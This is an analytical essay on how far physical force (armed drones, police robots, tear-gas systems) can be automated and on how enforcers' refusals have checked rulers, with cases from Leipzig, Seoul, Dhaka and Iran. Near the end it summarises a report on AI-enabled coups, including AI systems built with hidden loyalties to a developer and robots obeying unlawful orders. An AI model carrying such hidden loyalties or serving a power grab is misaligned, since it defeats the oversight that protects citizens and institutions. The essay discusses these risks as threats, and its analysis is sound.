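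Armed robots are nevertheless attacking in larger groups. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* describes an attack by 28 robots in November 2026. Eighteen carried anti-tank weapons, two carried grenade launchers and eight were meant to blow themselves up. The Russian sources cited say their side repelled the attack.

Flying drones have become more autonomous than ground robots. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last seconds before impact. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that since 2025, software has steered large numbers of small Ukrainian drones onto their targets after their pilots lost contact, and that longer-range drones gained the same ability in 2026. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*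 estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. A pilot who objects to the attack can still refuse, but only before the software takes over.

Some drones, such as the Hornet, can detect, track and attack a target by themselves. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026, or over 100 a day, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. These facts don't show how often crews let the drones choose their own targets.

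The clearest account of fully autonomous killing is of a Ukrainian test in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to the front in a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they found. According to Tom's Hardware, people who then inspected the area with piloted drones concluded that the quadcopters had hit a truck and "a couple of soldiers". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.

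These drones could do without human judgement because their operators assumed that everyone in the area was an enemy. The same approach fails among civilians. In July 2026 a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system reportedly selected a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukrainian officials say they keep humans in the decision because there are children and old people near the front.

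Autonomous weapons are still a small part of the war. Bidochko quotes the head of a robotics company, who estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

### Gas from turrets and drones

A machine that disperses a crowd has to move people without killing them, though it doesn't have to identify anyone. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed pairs of turrets at two places in the West Bank, one of them above a refugee camp. The turrets fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. Software tracked the targets, and soldiers controlled the weapons. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi, and the farmers flew kites to tangle the propellers.

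Software could release tear gas without an operator. A camera can count the people in a square, and a simple program could release the gas whenever the count passes 50. A ruler who wanted to keep a square empty could probably build this now, but the device would also gas a funeral or a school trip of that size. Gas alone would not keep out people who have masks or who come back when the air clears. Police usually follow gas with lines of officers who push the crowd away and arrest those who stay.

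### Police robots

Most police robots watch, talk or carry equipment. *Regulating Police Robots (2023)* separates the use of force from their other functions, such as emergency response and patrol. It also notes that the robots differ widely in how much they can do on their own.

China has gone furthest in combining patrol with force. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes Chinese robots that patrol by themselves most of the time and compare faces with a list of wanted people. When one finds a match, it follows the person until officers arrive. Other models can knock a suspect over or fire a net. A net may stop someone for a minute, but an officer still has to cut them out, handcuff them and take them away.

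The Gulf's best-known police robots use no force. In 2017 Dubai introduced a humanoid robot that could take crime reports and payments for fines, and its police said robots would make up a quarter of the force by 2030. Such robots do clerical work, so Dubai could reach that target without automating arrests.

American police mostly use robots to look inside dangerous places. In March 2024, Massachusetts state police sent a robot dog into a house to find an armed man. He knocked it over and shot it three times, and officers used tear gas before arresting him. New York's police tested Knightscope's K5 security robot in the Times Square subway station. It could not climb stairs, officers accompanied it, and the city ended the trial within months.

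In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to hold a man down. During a standoff at a motel, they used it to fire tear gas into his room. When he came out, they drove it on top of him and pinned him to the ground until officers could arrest him. This was much cruder than an officer's grip, and an operator controlled the robot remotely throughout.

### Armed police drones

In 2016, Dallas police improvised a weapon by attaching explosives to a bomb-disposal robot. They drove it by remote control up to a gunman who had killed five officers, then detonated the explosives, killing him. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, American police had never killed anyone with a robot before.

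Companies have since begun to design drones that use force indoors. In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, proposed putting Tasers on drones to stop school shootings. Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing Thinks It Can Prevent* (2022) reported that Axon halted the project after nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned.

In June 2026, two events led the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) to issue a new warning, *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026). The chief executive of Skydio, a large supplier of American police drones, said on a podcast that it was "misguided" for a company to ban customers from using its products in ways it considered wrong. He was answering a question about the military, but EFF concluded that private companies' ethics now restrain armed police drones more than the law does. In November,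 Axon became the exclusive seller of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.* (Roebuck, 2026). Axon makes the Taser and now also sells many of the drones that could carry one, though it has not said that it will combine them.

EFF's other concern was Campus Guardian Angel, a company that planned to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. By October, Deltona High School in Florida had drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. Remote pilots fly them, and the company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, Roebuck (2026) reported in *Could drones stop a school shooter?* The drones can break through windows and are meant to incapacitate a gunman in about a minute, according to Von Quednow (2026) in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school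 shooting*. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported that schools in three states were due to have such drones.

Nobody has shown that these drones would stop a real attack. EFF points out that public demonstrations use motionless mannequins, and that a gunman who shoots at a drone may hit the pupils running away behind it. Even so, very few arrests would be as easy for a drone as a school shooting, where the target is holding a gun, almost any force against him is lawful, and the drone only has to delay him until the police arrive.

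The table shows how much these machines depend on people.

| Machine | Task | Control | People per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine or spring gun | Killing or denying an area | Autonomous | None after someone sets it |
| Sentry gun on the Gaza border | Killing or denying an area | Remote-controlled | An operator, who may cover several guns |
| Robots and drones at Lyptsi | Killing | Remote-controlled | About three |
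| Drone that steers itself after losing contact | Killing | Supervised | At least one pilot until contact ends |
| Quadcopter in "Terminator mode" | Killing | Autonomous | A launch crew of unknown size |
| Turret or drone that fires tear gas | Dispersing | Remote-controlled | At least one |
| School drone with pepper gel | Disabling an attacker | Remote-controlled | A remote pilot |
| Chinese robot with a net | Seizing, in part | Supervised | The officers who make the arrest |
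| Robot at the Lubbock motel | Holding, briefly | Remote-controlled | An operator and an arrest team |

Physical force is the least automated link when it means seizing and holding people, but not when it means killing them. Machines killed without supervision long before they could read number plates. A cell door can hold a prisoner, but people have to put the prisoner behind it. Dispersing crowds is partly automated, because machines can already deliver gas, but people choose when to fire it and deal with those who stay.

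### Bodies, stairs and batteries

Robots have difficulty moving even people who want to be moved. RIBA, an experimental nursing robot built in Japan, could lift a 61-kilogram patient from a bed in 2009, but such robots have not become common in hospitals. Restraining someone who resists arrest is harder than lifting a patient who lies still, because the person may twist, go limp, bite or grab the robot, and each movement changes where the robot can safely push.

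Safety limits for industrial robots illustrate why restraining a person is hard to automate. An international standard for robots that work beside people limits the steady force on a worker's chest to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, which an adult can easily push away. A robot would have to exceed that limit to hold someone down, and pressing a little too hard or too long can stop the person breathing. Restraint by humans carries the same risk, and police officers have killed people this way.

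Robots are getting better at some of the skills needed to restrain a person. In May 2025, humanoids fought in a kickboxing tournament in Hangzhou, China, and often got up by themselves after a fall, though people chose their punches and kicks. Still, no one appears to have demonstrated a robot that can handcuff a struggling adult without injuring them. This will probably be the longest-lasting engineering limit. It could last into the 2030s, but robots that care for old people need many of the same skills, and the market for them is large enough to fund their development.

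Unpredictable places are less of an obstacle than they were at the start of 2026. In April, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explained that most ground robots use wheels or tracks, can't climb or jump as infantry can, and need a constant link to an operator. It called autonomous driving a massive challenge. In November, a Ukrainian robot drove almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, according to *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026).

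Soldiers had scanned that route with a laser beforehand. Police could do the same for a city's streets, where driving is easier than on a shelled road, so terrain may stop being a serious obstacle outdoors within a few years. But police can't scan the inside of a suspect's flat before entering. Inside, the robot has to deal with a locked door, a dog and a sofa across the hallway, and the resident can rearrange the furniture.

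The need to recharge and repair robots limits armies more than it would limit police. A Ukrainian army spokesperson quoted in Small Wars Journal said there is "never enough" battery life or ammunition. Bidochko cites a manufacturer that said one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day in 2025. A police robot could charge at the station and would rarely encounter mines. A four-legged robot that runs for 90 minutes can last through most arrests, though not an all-day protest. Police would also need mechanics to keep the fleet working.

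The shortage of operators may matter more than any of these. Bidochko reports that each additional drone generally needs another person to control it. A force of 1,000 robots with one operator each needs as many people on duty as a force of 1,000 officers, plus mechanics. If one operator could supervise ten robots, it would need 100 operators. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian units have flown more than a hundred missions with software that selects which drone in a small group strikes first, though building large swarms has proved harder than expected. Better software would reduce the need for operators sooner in killing and patrolling than in arrests, which often require several officers to concentrate on one person.

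### Proportion and mistakes

The law usually permits police to use no more force than the situation requires. An officer has to judge whether the object in someone's hand is a phone or a gun, whether the person is about to attack or only frightened, and whether they are still resisting. Software is getting better at interpreting such scenes, but the police would have to test it on struggles they can't safely stage. Body camera footage could supply many examples, though it would also contain officers' mistakes.

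Tokson argues that the law should limit force by robots more strictly than force by human officers, because the pain, fear, confusion and stress that help to justify an officer's force don't apply to machines. Governing makes a similar point about officers' right to search people for weapons, since a robot does not have to fear for its life. Police could therefore order robots to back away or wait when an officer might shoot. This would make proportionate force easier to automate if the suspect was not threatening anyone else. But a government that wanted harsh robots could just as easily set them to fire early.

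Mistakes in using force are a bigger problem because the government cannot undo physical harm. Australia could refund Robodebt's victims, but nobody can reverse the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. If armed drones had acted on every face recognition alert in London in 2025, they would have hurt or killed the 12 people the software wrongly flagged and roughly 2,100 others, many of whom had done nothing that justified an arrest.

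Better identification reduces such errors, but governments still have to decide how many to accept. The automation of force therefore lags partly by choice, and governments choose differently in different places. Ukraine keeps a person involved in decisions to use force where civilians live, but has reportedly tested weapons without human involvement in an area where it expected only soldiers. A ruler who sees protesters as enemies might accept the same error rate in a city as on a battlefield.

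### Lawsuits, protests and wages

Legal liability discourages companies and police forces from letting machines use force on their own. Briney had to pay damages for the injury his spring gun caused, and a city would expect a lawsuit if its robot seriously injured the wrong person. Manufacturers can be held liable too. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software, even though the driver admitted he had been looking for his phone. If a remote pilot controls the machine, the manufacturer can try to blame the pilot.

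Liability restrains the automation of force only as long as victims can win in court. A legislature could give police robots immunity, and a ruler who controls the judges could defeat the lawsuits without changing the law. Liability therefore slows automation most in countries where courts hold the police accountable, and people there have the least reason to fear automated force.

Public resistance has delayed the automation of physical force by a few years. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors backed a policy that let police robots kill in some circumstances, then reversed themselves within days after an outcry. EFF had warned that the policy's broad wording would let officers bring armed robots to every arrest. New York's police gave up a robot dog in 2021 after protests and bought new ones in 2023. Four years after Axon stopped its Taser drone, another company was putting drones in schools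 for much the same purpose, with pepper gel instead of a stun gun.

Laws could prolong the delay, but few exist. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but not less lethal ones. Guariglia (2026) therefore overstates the case slightly in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* when he writes that no laws protect Americans from armed police machines. A Massachusetts bill would also have stopped police from using robots to restrain people, according to Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*, but it failed. A round of UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the talks will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

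Cheap labour may delay the automation of physical force longer than protest does. Where wages are low, replacing an officer with a robot saves less money. The authorities in Xinjiang, for example, hired assistants to staff their thousands of small police stations. Officers also do many kinds of work. An officer can drive, climb stairs, calm a drunk, write a report and carry a child out of a fire, and a robot that can do only one of these replaces little of the officer's work.

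*War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) explains military robots in the same way. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so even an inferior robot is worth buying if it saves a soldier. Russia has more soldiers and less access to advanced electronics, so it has less reason to replace soldiers with robots. Bidochko's figures fit this explanation, since Russia has at least 32 models of ground robot but runs far fewer missions than Ukraine.

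The price of labour also depends on how many people are willing to do the work. About 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers are absent without leave and some 2 million men are avoiding mobilisation, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). A ruler whose police began to desert would face a similar shortage. Widespread refusal could then lead the ruler to automate faster, which would make further refusal less effective. That could happen only if suitable machines were already for sale, because a ruler facing a mutiny has only days or weeks to respond.

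### Whether war will close the gap first

One could accept all of this but argue that the lag is specific to policing. An army may use far more force than the police and can accept losing machines, and a country fighting for survival doesn't wait for ethical review. Severini expects machines to take over more of the fighting while people move into maintenance and training, and argues that robots solve the problems of desertion and mutiny. Governments could then turn the same machines on their own citizens. Police already fly drones and use robots that armies developed first.

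In Ukraine, denying an area to the enemy now takes far fewer people at the front than it once did, though many more fly the drones and load the guns from behind it. Livingstone reports that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or one person for every 400 to 800 metres. They rely heavily on drones, sensors, mines and artillery to keep Russian troops out. Ukraine planned to order another 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, according to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). Orders on that scale will probably lower the price of such machines for police as well.

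But the machines have replaced people in some tasks more than in others. RAND notes that because most ground robots are remotely operated, they protect soldiers without greatly reducing the number an army needs. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, writes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings and to hold ground. Clearing a building is the military task most like an arrest at someone's home, but an army can destroy the building instead. Armies therefore have much more reason to improve robots' navigation, aim and resistance to jamming than to give them a gentle grip.

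Severini also argues that fighting with robots makes war easier for the public to accept, which would give governments another reason to buy them. The evidence is mixed. *Do Robots Lure Us to War? (2026)*, a doctoral dissertation published by RAND, used a game-theoretic model and concluded that autonomous weapons could make war slightly more likely by lowering its cost and improving the chance of success. But it found no significant effect of robots on Russians' support for a military intervention. The research dates from 2023, before most of Ukraine's ground robots existed.

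The war has produced one substitute for physically seizing people. Kryzhanivska reports that a video from January 2026 shows several Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot, and in April President Zelensky said that unmanned machines alone had captured a position whose defenders surrendered. The robots didn't have to grip anyone, because the soldiers walked into captivity to avoid being killed. Police could use an armed drone in the same way, ordering a man out of his house and into a van that drives itself to a prison. Most of the parts needed for this already exist.

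The method fails when the person refuses to move. Suppose 5,000 people sit down in a square and link arms. Officers can carry them off, and if each protester takes four officers ten minutes, 400 officers would need a little over eight hours to clear the square. Armed drones could gas the protesters, but if they stayed, the drones would have to shoot them or leave them there. A ruler who needs the square cleared without a massacre therefore still needs the officers. A ruler willing to kill, as Iran's government was in January 2026, could clear it with weapons like those Ukraine reportedly tested in 2024, and would need people only to launch and maintain them.

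## When enforcers refuse: what human cooperation has decided

The argument's fourth premise is that rulers need human cooperation as long as any indispensable link depends on people who can refuse. This need restrains a ruler only if people sometimes refuse in large enough numbers to change the outcome.

### From La Boétie to Arendt

Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, set out the idea behind the premise in his mid-sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He wrote that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he has to watch and strike people with the eyes and hands that others lend him. In his account, five or six close associates control 600 people who profit under them, those 600 control 6,000 more, and so on. If they all stopped serving the tyrant, he would fall without anyone attacking him.

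In 1741 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that a ruler needs the support of fewer people than La Boétie had claimed. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, by their opinion. La Boétie's view implies that a general strike can bring down a ruler whose guards are loyal, whereas Hume's implies that a ruler whom nearly everyone hates can survive as long as his guards think they should obey him or that they benefit from obeying.

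Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist, argued in *On Violence* (1970) that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers who support him, and weapons are useless once the people holding them stop obeying. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by removing the human factor and letting "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he pleased.

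The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a strategy for protest movements. In an interview published by the Belfer Center at Harvard, Erica Chenoweth, who studies such movements, drew on Sharp to argue that those in power depend entirely on the cooperation of people in various "pillars of support". But even a ruler who depends entirely on cooperation may need it from only a few thousand people.

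### Refusing, defecting, stalling and leaking

An officer who openly refuses tells a superior that he will not carry out an order. Defection goes further. Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* defines it as withdrawing support from the government, as when soldiers stop obeying and leave their posts. Slow-walking, which researchers call shirking, means carrying out an order late, badly or only on paper, as the officials in Xinjiang did when they filled in forms without investigating anyone. A leaker may carry out the order in full but tells outsiders about it, as whoever passed on the secret bulletin from Xinjiang did.

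Slow-walking is usually the safest of these for the person doing it, because a superior can't easily tell it from incompetence. It can also stop an order before it does harm, whereas a leak often comes out only afterward. Tokson points out that fully automating enforcement could remove both the people who might leak and those who might hesitate.

Protesters' methods seem to affect how security forces show disloyalty. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw support from it. Desertion and switching sides are more common when the opposition is violent. A movement that waits for soldiers to switch sides may therefore overlook the more common ways they help it.

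### Counting defections

Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Security forces defected in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders as defections, not individual desertions.

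Its most striking figure is that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. This refers to the odds of success against failure, not the chance of success. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign that would succeed twice for every three times it failed has a 40 percent chance of success. Multiplying its odds by 46 gives about 31 successes for every failure, or a 97 percent chance, which is about two and a half times as high.

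The figure is also based on only 94 campaigns, and Stephan and Chenoweth say their data cannot establish cause, because the data don't record the order of events. Soldiers may have defected because the government was already falling. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Christoph Dworschak in which security forces decide whether to defect partly by judging who is likely to win.

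Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large defection. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and bureaucrats changed sides instead. East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975, won independence even though the soldiers obeyed. In 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession there and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker recorded the massacre, which caused outrage abroad. After Indonesia's dictator fell in 1998, foreign pressure helped bring about a referendum, in which almost 80 percent of voters chose independence. These cases support La Boétie's broad version of the theory over Hume's narrow one.

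Researchers now dispute part of this work. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book they developed from the article. That month Crabtree and Holbein (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book had misreported some results and that modest changes to the statistics altered its findings. Chenoweth and Stephan defended the evidence in an August working paper listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*. The dispute is mainly over whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones, which matters less here than whether defection helps them.

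A more important limitation is that Stephan and Chenoweth, as they acknowledge, could not include campaigns that governments crushed at the start. Enforcers were most likely to have obeyed in those cases, so the data probably make refusal look more common than it is.

### Twenty-nine weapons

If rulers need people to hold the weapons, better weapons should let them rely on fewer people. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) tested whether better weapons also make democracy less likely. They recorded when each independent country adopted 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010, from the flintlock musket to the combat helicopter, and compared the adoption dates with the country's form of government.

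Strong autocrats may buy more weapons, so a correlation between weapons and autocracy would prove little. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's arsenal from what other countries had adopted, giving closer countries more weight because weapons tend to spread between nearby countries. They then used the predicted arsenals to estimate the effect of weapons on democratisation.

In any given year, an autocracy with the best weapons is about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become a democracy than one with the worst, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*. That difference adds up over a decade or two. An update, *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025), found that the start of a resistance movement raised the chance of democratisation a year later by 15 percentage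 points in autocracies with less advanced arms than the median, allowing for income, but had no significant effect in better-armed ones.

Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) reran the original analysis in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* and found that the main results hardly changed when they gave older weapons less weight or left out any one country, decade or region. They were less sure that the geographical prediction is unrelated to income and war, which could affect democratisation in other ways.

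In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender attribute the result to advanced weapons, which let a small loyal force hold off a large unarmed crowd. Wingender said in Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* that modern autocrats need "fewer loyal men". Their study didn't measure whether soldiers obeyed, so this explanation is plausible but only indirectly supported.

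Advanced arms made every kind of regime change less likely except military coups. Tanks and helicopters need crews, and a crew can turn its weapon on the ruler as easily as on a crowd. The weapons therefore protected rulers from their subjects but not from their soldiers, as Hume would have expected. Hariri and Wingender suggest that good equipment makes an army more able to seize power but less inclined to, and the two effects may cancel out.

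### What the guards stand to lose

Security forces can let a ruler down for money as well as for reasons of conscience. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) models the financial motive mathematically. The ruler gives a security service a budget *B*. The service spends an amount *S* on protecting the ruler and keeps the rest, and the ruler can't see how it divides the money. The government survives with probability *αS*, where *α* measures the service's competence. If the government falls, the service loses a share *γ* of what it kept, but the remainder is safe, perhaps in a foreign bank account.

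The service can therefore expect to end up with (*B* − *S*)(1 − *γ* + *γαS*). The amount of protection that makes this as large as possible is

*S* = *B*/2 − (1 − *γ*)/(2*αγ*),

or nothing, if the formula gives a negative number. The table is for a budget of 0.6 and a competence of 1.

| Share the service loses if the ruler falls | Spent on protection | Kept by the service | Chance the government survives |
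|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.175 | 0.425 | 17.5% |
| 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0% |

Even a security service that would lose everything if the ruler fell keeps half the budget for itself, because it protects the ruler only to enjoy what it has taken. Dragu and Gieczewski also find that where corruption is worse, rulers spend more on security and get less protection, so a large security budget can be a sign of weakness.

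A ruler can also choose guards who depend on the regime's survival. In *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, Paine models a choice between a personally loyal army and a professional one. Loyalists expect to do badly under a new government, so they have more reason than professionals to repress ordinary opposition. A strong revolutionary movement may push the ruler towards professionals, who fight it better but make a coup more likely.

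Automation may shrink this problem without ending it, because the officials who buy and maintain drones can still move part of their budget abroad or look for a job with the next government. Both models also treat the security force as a single decision-maker, but each officer watches what the others do, so a refusal can spread within hours.

### Leipzig, Seoul and Dhaka

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and even more informers in a country of 16 million. It had drawn up lists of tens of thousands of people to arrest or watch in a crisis. On 8 October 1989, as protests grew, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, ordered the arrests to begin. Local Stasi offices ignored the order, according to a history by John Koehler that Dragu and Gieczewski cite.

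The next evening about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, past thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. The acting local party chief asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and let the march go ahead. The Soviet Union had made clear that its troops in East Germany would not help. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi had already identified its opponents, and the plan failed only at the stage where people had to go out and seize them.

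South Koreans at more than one level of command refused to enforce martial law. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to overturn it. Tokson describes staff barricading the doors and a party spokeswoman grabbing a soldier's rifle. The soldier pointed it at her, she asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. According to later testimony, Yoon told the special forces commander to drag lawmakers out, and the commander did not pass the order on. Soldiers sent to the election commission reportedly stopped at a convenience store for instant noodles. Lawmakers voted 190–0 to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it.

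A senior intelligence official, Hong Jang-won, testified that the head of military counterintelligence had asked him to help trace politicians whom the army wanted to arrest, and that he did not act on the request. His refusal came at the identification stage, before anyone needed force. It is the easiest of the night's refusals to bypass through automation, because software with access to phone networks could locate the politicians without his help, though soldiers would still have had to bring them in.

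In Bangladesh, thousands of other enforcers obeyed before the army refused. Police and other forces had spent weeks shooting at protesters who wanted Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina to resign. On 4 August 2024 she imposed a curfew. That night the army chief and his generals decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce it, Reuters reported. Hasina fled to India the next day as crowds marched towards her residence. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died in the protests, most of them shot by security forces.

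### Iran's cameras and Iran's soldiers

Iran automated detection for one law, the dress code that requires women to cover their hair. After mass protests in 2022 over the death of Mahsa Amini, whom the morality police had arrested for breaking the code, the authorities installed cameras to find women without headscarves. Police said they would identify the women and text them warnings. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that many women kept defying the code.

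The cameras also did not stop a much larger revolt, which began in late December 2025 with protests over the collapse of Iran's currency and spread to all 31 provinces. On 8 January 2026 the government cut off the internet, and over the next two days its forces killed protesters on a scale the country had not seen in decades. No large unit is known to have refused orders. The foreign militias that fought for the government had fewer ties to the people they were shooting at than Iranian forces did.

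The number of deaths is uncertain. The Iranian government put it at 3,117. HRANA, a US-based human rights group, had confirmed about 7,000 by February and was still checking thousands of other reports. Anastasopoulos and Lian's figure of 30,000 also appeared in Time magazine, which attributed it to two unnamed officials at Iran's health ministry. It is an estimate, not a count of identified victims. Even the government's figure is more than twice the UN's highest estimate for Bangladesh.

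| Case | What the authorities wanted | Who held back | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1989 | Arrest known opponents | Local Stasi offices | Force (seizing) | The government fell within months |
| South Korea, 2024 | Trace politicians and clear the parliament | An intelligence official, commanders and soldiers | Identification and force | Martial law ended within hours |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Enforce a curfew against crowds | The army | Force (dispersing) | The prime minister fled the next day |
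| Iran, 2026 | Crush a national uprising | No large unit | None | The government survived |

In the first three cases, people held back at the step that machines do worst. But Iran's government was willing to kill protesters, so it didn't need to seize them gently or hold them for long. Killing takes fewer people and, as the war in Ukraine has shown, is much easier to automate.

### How often enforcers obey

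A sceptic could say that Leipzig and Seoul are famous because they are unusual, and that enforcers nearly always obey. There is a good deal of historical evidence for this. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion in Józefów, Poland, ordered his men to shoot the town's Jews, but offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to do it. The historian Christopher Browning found that about a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted at once. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

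A senior commander's refusal can also fail. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced and imprisoned him, and in June the army cleared the city, killing at least hundreds of people. Xu's refusal had little effect because other commanders were willing to obey.

Protest movements have also been losing more often. Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, and the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* quotes Chenoweth as saying that "authoritarianism is winning". Obedient enforcers are only one possible reason, since Chenoweth also found that recent movements were smaller and relied more on street protests than on strikes.

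Counting refusals understates how much the possibility of refusal restrains rulers. A ruler who expects soldiers to disobey may never give the order, since an open mutiny would expose the government's weakness. Historians then have no refusal to record. The same fear may lead a ruler to negotiate early or keep the army out of a dispute.

Refusal doesn't always lead to freer government. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar that had helped install the president told soldiers not to fire on protesters. Within days the unit had removed him and its colonel had taken power.

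How much refusal protects people depends on how many enforcers the ruler needs. Even if 90 percent of an army of 100,000 refused to fire on protesters, the ruler would still have 10,000 willing soldiers. If holding the capital takes 20,000, the refusal probably brings the government down, but if better weapons have cut that number to 5,000, the ruler can hold it without those who refused. Hariri and Wingender's results suggest that weapons have been lowering this number for two centuries, starting long before any of them could fire without a person.

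## Which link decides when human cooperation is no longer needed

According to the argument about the order of automation, rulers will stop needing human cooperation when machines take over physical force, because that is the last link to be automated. A ruler might manage without most enforcers long before machines can do all of their work, though, if better weapons let a small loyal force hold a capital. Other writers expect surveillance or office work to matter more, and some doubt that the change will come at any one link.

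### Force as the last chance to refuse

The argument for force as the deciding link is that soldiers can remove and replace a clerk who refuses to sign an order, but the clerk has no way to remove the soldiers.

The political scientist Heather Roff applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. She starts from a theory in which every leader depends on a winning coalition, the group whose support keeps the leader in power. Leaders have to reward its members with money, status or policies, or the members may turn to a rival. Where a regime relies on violence, the people who carry it out are part of the coalition. Autonomous weapons would not need such rewards, so a ruler with enough of them could intimidate the coalition instead of rewarding it.

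Roff concedes that rulers also need institutions, which are full of people. But every regime of terror so far has relied on human enforcers, who can be corrupt, insincere or jealous, so past regimes are a poor guide to one without them. She writes that people might eventually rise up against such a regime, but in some countries they might not, and its survival there would encourage imitators.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to democracies. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines could remove this protection in four ways:

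- A head of state insists that military robots obey him personally, even when his orders break the law.
- A developer builds a hidden loyalty to himself into systems that the army then buys.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else takes control of the robots.
- A company or an official uses AI to design and build a private army too quickly and secretly for anyone to stop it.

The report is about a future in which AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, and robots can fully replace soldiers. No army has such robots yet, but a coup would not require a fully automated army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

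A ruler with plenty of weapons may still struggle to extract much wealth from the country. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. One commenter replies that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the people living there. Another thinks that a state living off mines and robots would need less popular support. How much cooperation a ruler needs probably depends on where the ruler's money comes from. A government that taxes shops and offices loses revenue when it terrorises the people who work in them, but one that sells oil loses much less.

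Opponents could also get such weapons. Von Knebel (2026) notes in *Tearing at the Seams* that some researchers expect fully autonomous weapons to become widely available to groups outside government within two decades. That would make it more dangerous for a ruler to ignore the population, but it would also make life more dangerous for everyone else.

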